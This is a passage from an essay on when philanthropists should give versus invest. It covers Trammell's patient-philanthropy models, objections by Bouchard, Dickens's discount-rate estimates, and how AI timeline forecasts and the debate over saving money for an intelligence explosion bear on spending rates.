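where F is the size of the impatient fund relative to the patient one, and 5 is the ratio of the two discount rates. Funds of equal size change places after about 72 years. If the patient donor starts with only 1% of the money, the wait is about 250 years. With equal funds, the impatient donor begins by spending 3% of its money a year, compared with the 2.5% it would spend if it were alone. Trammell calls this the less patient side's "first-mover advantage".

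Trammell roughly estimates that a patient donor to a narrow cause with one other funder would wait about fifty years before giving. This assumes that the two funds start at the same size, that the patient donor is perfectly patient and that the other is as impatient as people usually are. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until the fund held a large share of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years. Trammell accepts that the fund would probably never reach that share, but he still thinks the policy has the highest expected value. If a fund has a 0.5% chance of being lost each year, it has a 78% chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand.

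Small patient donors gain the most from waiting, relative to what they would achieve by spending on an impatient schedule. Their money would make little difference while other donors are spending heavily, but it may be almost all the funding left once those donors have run out. The earlier *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) also considers paying less patient partners to spend later. With this option, patient donors often do best to invest everything until they can afford subsidies large enough to bring about the spending schedule they prefer. The paper concludes that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, whether they want to improve human welfare in the near term or the long-run future.

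All of this assumes that the donors want to fund the same thing and disagree only about when. If no impatient donor supports the cause, the patient donor is again the sole funder and should spend something every year.

An exceptional opportunity can also justify spending early. Trammell did not think COVID-19 was one, because most of the damage would come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors were already willing to pay for the response. He would save the money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. For him to spend now, this particular year or decade would have to stand out, not just this century. If leverage over the future stayed high for 400 years, he would still invest first and spend near the end of that period, with far more money. He accepted that the present would stand out if AI were about to transform society.

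Founders Pledge put the idea into practice with its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which started with $1 million and the hope of raising $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). Trammell, who defends the fund's approach in "Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World", sat on its four-person management committee. He expected the fund to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding".

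### Could the recipients invest the money themselves?

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, compares two ways of using $10 billion. A foundation could invest it in an index fund returning 7% a year and give poor people $8.68 trillion after a century. Or it could give the $10 billion now through GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers, and the recipients could invest it in the same fund and end up with the same amount. If they would rather spend the money on food or medicine, Bouchard takes this as a sign that spending it benefits them more.

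Trammell replied that his argument depends on recipients being impatient, or caring less about their descendants than about themselves, and therefore saving less than would be best for the whole family line. In his view, a donor who wants to serve the whole line should be "more patient than they [the recipients] prefer".

The reply is stronger for descendants than for the recipients themselves. Holding back money so that a poor woman will have more at 60 overrides her judgement about her own life, but saving it for her great-grandchildren does not, because she was never entitled to decide how much they matter. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that recipients' preferences cannot settle the question if the people most worth helping will live three generations from now. Bouchard suggested giving fewer people much larger sums, such as $1 million each to 10,000 people, so that they could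 afford to invest. The recipients would still decide how much to leave to their heirs, so this does not answer Trammell's objection if they care too little about later generations.

### Could saving a life become too expensive?

Bouchard's second argument is that even if the foundation's money grows, it might save fewer lives later because each life could cost much more to save. At $5,500 per life, near the top of the range estimated by the charity evaluator GiveWell, $10 billion saves about 1,818,000 lives today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million in 2126. The $8.68 trillion would then save 1,157,000 lives, 36% fewer.

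In this calculation, c is about 7.5% a year, slightly above the 7% return. A small change reverses the result, since waiting is better if the cost in 2126 is below about $4.8 million. The calculation also assumes that all the poorest countries catch up. If even one large region stagnates, a patient donor can spend the money there.

Past trends give a much lower figure for cash transfers. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* compares a 5.2% real return on global shares over 125 years with 2.62% yearly growth in income at the world's 10th percentile. If those rates continued and η were 1, a small gift invested for a century would do about 12 times as much good as one given now. But the best charities do far more per dollar than cash transfers, and they could run out of room for funding much sooner. When a reader raised this objection, the author replied that the number of charities GiveWell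 had found to beat cash grew from three in 2015 to seven in 2018, but three years is too short a record to support a forecast for a century.

Trammell accepts that giving now may be better than waiting exactly 100 years. He claims only that giving at some later date is probably better than giving now, until patient donors control a large share of the funding for the people they want to help. This claim is hard to refute by comparing giving now with giving at any one later date, but it is also less useful to a donor, who needs to know when to give and whether the fund is likely to survive until then.

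### Would the law allow it?

Bouchard also objects that such funds are illegal in most Western democracies, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, and that the law has good reason to limit the wealth and power foundations can build up. Trammell described looser rules when he spoke to Wiblin and colleagues. American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but he said that charitable trusts in the United States and Britain did not have to. He added that a proposal to extend the 5% minimum to British trusts had failed, but that similar ones could return if patient funds grew.

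A payout rule of this kind would seriously undermine the strategy, because a fund that earns 5% and pays out 5% never grows. At η = 1, a sole funder with a δ of 0.5% would think it best to spend 0.5% of its fund each year, and the rule would make it spend ten times that.

Trammell says his argument is compatible with a significant yearly risk of expropriation. A risk that rises as the fund grows is more troubling, because the longest waits in his model end only when patient donors hold a large share of all the money, which is also when governments would have the most reason to tax the funds or break them up. Bouchard thinks governments would almost certainly ban funds that large. Trammell has suggested that many donors could keep separate funds and follow a common schedule, which might attract less attention than one giant foundation. The problem is smaller for a narrow cause, where a fund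 can become the main source of money while remaining tiny compared with the economy.

### Other ways to be patient

Instead of holding financial assets, a patient donor can pay to recruit other donors or train researchers. This can also produce more resources later, and may earn a higher return than the stock market. Trammell agrees, and counts some of this work as investment. In 2018 he limited his argument to donors who want to spend money in a given year to raise welfare around that year, and said it did not apply to funding research.

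Recruitment has to meet several conditions to beat an index fund. The new supporters must be willing to invest or recruit in turn, because the growth stops if they spend everything the following year. Trammell therefore preferred long conversations with a few wealthy donors to mass publicity. Recruitment also redirects existing money, and the people easiest to persuade might have given to something similar anyway. A donor who counts everything the recruits give as a gain will overestimate the return.

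Research is like an investment when it makes all later spending more effective by some percentage. Even then, funding it now has to do more good than investing the money and funding more research later. If a question will affect decisions only in a hundred years and takes twenty years to answer, the donor can wait eighty years and hire a much larger team. Research on when to give is an exception, because the answer could change what donors do with their money this year. Trammell pointed out that this was his own work, and admitted that he had not calculated whether funding it would do more good than investing.

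## How large the risks are, and whether advanced AI means spending sooner

The best spending rate for a patient donor depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. In 2020, Dickens gathered the estimates he could find and converted them into yearly rates.

### Dickens's estimates from 2020

| Reason to discount | Yearly rate | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001–0.2% | A 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong (low end); a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom and Aird's database of published estimates (high end) |
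| Superintelligent AI makes money useless | 0.001–3% | Pamlin and Armstrong, surveys of AI experts, and the forecasting site Metaculus |
| Expropriation | 0–0.05% | Russia and China, the only nationwide seizures among 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018 |
| Institutional value drift | 0.5% | Trammell's quick look at long-lived foundations and other institutions |
| Individual value drift | 10% | Surveys of effective altruists |
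| Changing opportunities | −10% to +10% | Dickens's judgement, partly from GiveWell's cost estimates |

Estimates of extinction risk vary enormously. Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from everything except AI at 0.13% over a century, while participants in the 2008 survey put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%.

For AI, Dickens started from a 2020 Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance that machines would match human abilities by 2043, or about 3% a year. To get an upper bound, he assumed that money would always lose its value afterwards, either because everyone was dead or because everyone had all they needed. The first case is part of the extinction hazard (h), and the second is part of opportunity decline (c).

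Dickens estimated a total discount rate of 0.5% to 2.3% for an institution, excluding changes in opportunities. The upper ends of the ranges in his table add up to about 3.75%. He may have reached 2.3% by adding 0.5% for value drift to 1.8% for AI, the highest rate from the expert surveys, and treating extinction as part of the AI risk.

Institutions keep their aims so much longer than individuals that the difference should affect what a donor does. With a 10% chance each year of changing aims, a person has about a one-in-three chance of still holding the same aims after ten years, whereas a foundation at 0.5% has a 95% chance. Moving the money into a foundation is therefore worth more than finding an investment that beats the stock market by nine points a year. The 10% rate best fits people who plan to give out of future income, because someone who has already put money into an account reserved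 for charity can change causes but cannot take the money back for personal use.

Changing opportunities matter more than all the institutional risks together, because their possible effect on the discount rate spans 20 percentage points and nobody is sure whether it is positive or negative. Adjusted for inflation, GiveWell's estimate for its most cost-effective charity fell from $2,066 per life saved, or equivalent benefit, in 2012 to $443 in 2019. Dickens warned against taking these figures literally but thought cheaper deworming explained much of the later fall. Donors might learn even faster in less studied fields, but other donors might also fund the best projects first.

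Suppose the other risks come to 2% a year and investments return 5%. If c is +10%, the discount rate on spending is 12%, and waiting ten years halves the good a fund can do. If c is −10%, the rate is −8%, and waiting ten years multiplies the good by 3.7. With a negative rate, waiting would do more good even if the money earned nothing. The rate can't stay negative forever, since there must be some best use of money and donors can only get so close to finding it. Dickens guessed a rate of 0.5% to 1% for global poverty and a negative rate for more neglected causes.

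### Turning an AI forecast into a yearly rate

The AI estimates have changed most since 2020. If an event has a probability p of happening within T years, and the hazard is constant, the yearly hazard is

−ln(1 − p) / T

A 50% chance within seven years is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.693 / 7, or about 9.9% a year. If money becomes useless when the event happens, a sole funder with an elasticity (η) of 1 should spend about 10% of the remaining fund each year, plus a little for the other risks. If money becomes useless in only half of cases and otherwise keeps its value, the rate is about 5%.

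Some forecasters now expect the change much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecasts, from the AI Futures Project, assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group's main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research.

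A broader panel gave much later dates in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI meant AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. If AGI did arrive, the median date was 2050. Together these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

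| Forecast | Yearly hazard, and spending rate if money always becomes useless | Spending rate if it does so in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| About 40% by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% within seven years | 9.9% | 5% |
| 35% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | 38% | 19% |
| 65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | 92% | 46% |

These are continuous rates, so spending at 92% would use up about 60% of a fund in a year if it earned nothing.

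Recent experience favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the panel's own survey, members expected AI to handle software tasks of three to four hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. A model reached the low end of that range before the survey had closed.

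Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon change a lot, though. Less than three months before the November update, the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By the update, all the forecasters thought 2027 was likely. A funder who had set a spending plan in August would have had to revise it in November.

A constant hazard also fits such a forecast badly, because most of the risk falls in a short period. If 2028 comes and money is still useful, the donor should recalculate the rate rather than keep spending at 38% or 92%. A charitable fund might also keep its value for months or years after AI can do all office work, and be more useful than ever during that time.

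### Two models with very different answers

Dickens's 2021 model treats all funders of AI safety as one donor. Once a decade, the donor divides its capital between safety research and investment, without knowing when general AI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If the research falls short, humanity dies out. If it is enough, any money left over still does good, with diminishing returns set at η = 1.

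With a median arrival date for advanced AI around 2050, the best plan was to invest everything until a few decades before that date and then spend about 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AI had still not arrived. Even on this shorter timeline, the donor kept about half its capital through the first decade.

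Under a simpler model from May 2026, a donor would give away about 20% of starting wealth in the first year. The model came from a donor deciding how fast to give away money from a technology start-up, held in a charitable account. The donor assumed that money would have no use after AI transformed the world, and aimed to give equal amounts each year until then. If the change were certain to come in five years, the donor would give 20% a year, and if it were certain to come in ten, 10%. With even odds on the two dates, the donor would give 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

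The first-year share is an average of 1/T over the possible dates. Early dates raise this average more than late ones lower it, so a median of seven years leads to a first gift of about 20% rather than one-seventh (14%).

Only a small part of the gap between the models comes from their dates. Proportionally stretching the 2026 donor's timeline from seven years to ten would lower the first gift from 20% to about 14%. Most of the rest comes from the models' assumptions about unspent money. In the 2021 model, unspent money earns a return that pays for more research later, and it keeps its value if AI turns out to be safe. The 2026 model leaves out investment returns and gives leftover money no value. When Dickens earlier tried a version of his own model in which leftover money had no value, the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it.

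In the 2021 model, funders can also turn any amount of money into research instantly. This makes waiting look better than it is, because a funder who waits until the last few years may find too few researchers to hire.

### The case for holding money until the explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and progress becomes very fast. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue that large donors should spend most of their money during this period rather than before it. They expect donors who invest with AI in mind to earn perhaps 10 to 100 times their money, because markets do not seem to have priced in the coming progress in AI. At a 5% return, a tenfold gain takes about 46 years.

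They also expect a dollar to buy more. Charities today struggle to grow because good staff are hard to find, and AI that can fully replace human workers would remove that limit. A donor could direct large numbers of AI researchers to biodefence, information security, the study of how AI systems work internally, or neglected fields that need only thought, such as population ethics. Prices would shift quickly, and donors could find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains" if they adapted faster than big institutions.

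One can compare this view with the hazard calculation by letting m be the expected good a fund does after the transition, including any investment gains, relative to what it could do just before. If the transition has a yearly hazard a, a small donor should include

a × (1 − m)

in the discount rate on spending. When money always becomes useless, m is zero and the whole hazard counts. When m is above 1, the term is negative and fast AI progress becomes a reason to wait. Suppose investments grow tenfold and money turns out to be useless in half of cases. Then m is above 1 if, in the other half, each dollar does more than a fifth as much good as it does today. With hundredfold growth, a fiftieth is enough.

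So short timelines do not settle the matter by themselves. They make a larger, which gives more weight to whatever one believes about m.

The investment returns are the easiest part to doubt. A reader of the May 2026 model suggested expecting returns of 50% to 100% a year from funds that specialise in AI, partly because of their past results. The reader also reasoned that if AI and related industries grow from about 3% of the world's capital to nearly all of it, their owners might gain thirtyfold. The donor replied that everyone else can see the past results too, and that stocks that do unusually well for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards. The thirtyfold figure may also be too high, because if new investors pay for much of the growth, they will own much of the enlarged industry, and the early owners will gain less than the industry does.

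MacAskill and Davidson themselves raised several reasons for caution. New money could crowd out the donor's own, too much spending could attract grifters, and donors could lose their original values while they wait. To prevent this loss of values, they suggested irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation. MacAskill's main worry was that learning to give well on a large scale may take years of real-world trials, which more thinking by AI could not shorten.

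In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed paying for AI labour during the explosion, what money might buy after superintelligence, and why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving.

### Manifund's reply

MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. By August, Manifund, an organisation that makes grants and gives other people budgets to do so, had published a reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, which put the figure at 30% to 50%. Ignoring growth in the fund, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is 10% to 20%. The low end of Manifund's range is close to the yearly rate for a 50% hazard over seven years, and the high end is close to the first gift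 in the May 2026 model. Manifund's proposal would still have a large donor keep at least half its budget into the 2030s.

Its main argument is that the people most likely to fund this work later already hold their wealth in AI companies, so if AI shares rise tenfold, their giving will too. In Manifund's example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow to $10 billion, other donors' expected giving will have grown from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the donor will supply about 1% of the total.

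The tenfold return doesn't affect the donor's share in this example. That share would fall to 1% even if nobody's investments grew, because the other donors would still arrive. Under η = 1, which is roughly what Manifund assumes when it measures impact by share of funding, any return that all funders earn cancels out. A donor gains from AI investments only if they earn more than other funders do or if money in general has become more effective.

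The size of the loss depends on how much of the new money goes to the same cause. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported in November that Anthropic had gone public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe roughly estimates that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

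In Manifund's example, the donor's share would fall from 50% to about 2.6% if all $37 billion went to the cause, and to about 26% if only a twentieth did. In the second case, MacAskill's bargains would need to make money about twice as effective to justify waiting, compared with about fifty times as effective on Manifund's original figures.

Nobody knows yet where the new donors will give. Pollard mentions hopes for global health and animal welfare, but also uncertainty about what people at AI companies will want to support. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a donor who wants to act before they do has little time. In global health, *Bumi i IA-së në Silicon Valley po ndryshon filantropinë amerikane* (2026), Shqipmedia's Albanian reprint of an article from The Economist, warns that the cost of saving one more child could rise from about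 $5,000 in the coming years. A 50% rise over five years would by itself make c about 8%, more than an ordinary investment return.

Manifund also argues that some work takes time. New organisations have to find out what works and earn people's trust, and donors need practice before they can give away huge sums well. MacAskill partly agrees, since he thinks the best use of money now is often to prepare for faster and better giving later. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because they create organisations that can use more money in a few years. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how many good projects exist than about which ones to support.

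MacAskill saw current opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund pointed to American elections, on which it expected people to spend $20 billion in 2026. That shows elections can absorb a lot of money, but not that another million would change much, since heavy spending usually means the cheapest gains have already been made. Manifund also suggested giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it has some financial interest in the answer.

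Manifund's last objection is that if donors wait until AI can run their foundations and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, people may already have lost much of their influence. Manifund would rather spend while humans still hold power and use AI for the tasks it can do today.

### What money could still change

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected MacAskill's position more bluntly, in a passage that a reader quoted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). He argued that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend quickly to make it go well, because afterwards people will either have died or lost control, or be winning with plenty of funding, and "the points of highest leverage will be gone". In effect, he sets m close to zero in every case. He also objected that investing in AI may speed up the danger. This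 objection applies most clearly to new capital for AI companies, since buying listed shares from another investor gives the company no money directly.

His argument is strongest against holding money until after the transition. MacAskill and Davidson want to spend during it, when they think many important decisions will still be open. Their plan depends on the transition lasting long enough and on donors recognising it in time. A transition of several years would leave time for large grants, but one of a few months might end before a foundation's board could approve any.

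A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* traced the disagreement to different views about values and outcomes. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so steering towards the best of them may matter more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has more reason to wait, because it may become clearer during the intelligence explosion how to influence the future. A donor who mainly fears extinction has less reason to wait, because safety work has to be done before the systems it is meant to make safe are built. Another comment mentioned growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, which take years however much money is available.

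Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that a billionaire who gave everything this year would run out of the best projects to fund, whereas someone with $100,000 can give it all to a single good one. Trammell reaches the opposite result, that small patient donors gain most from waiting, but his model assumes that other funders are running out of money, whereas in Forethought's scenario they are about to receive it.

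Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, had already reached this conclusion about his own giving. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025), he imagined that others would give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9% of its funding this year but only 1% next year. He noted that Anthropic might fail, take years to go public or have employees who wanted to fund other things. At the time, the median date on a prediction market for a public offering was June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed in November 2026 at five times that valuation.

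Kaufman and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%, as he explained in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*. He thought money given now could help organisations prepare to use later donations. More importantly, he thought the next few years might decide whether powerful AI turned out well. He estimated about a 55% chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI, and about a 10% chance that things would go very badly.

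He made the decision partly because he expected savings to make a real difference to his own family only if the world stayed fairly normal, which he considered increasingly unlikely. He could also afford to be wrong, because the couple would still have about $1 million after paying off their house, and they rent out parts of the house for $4,800 a month.
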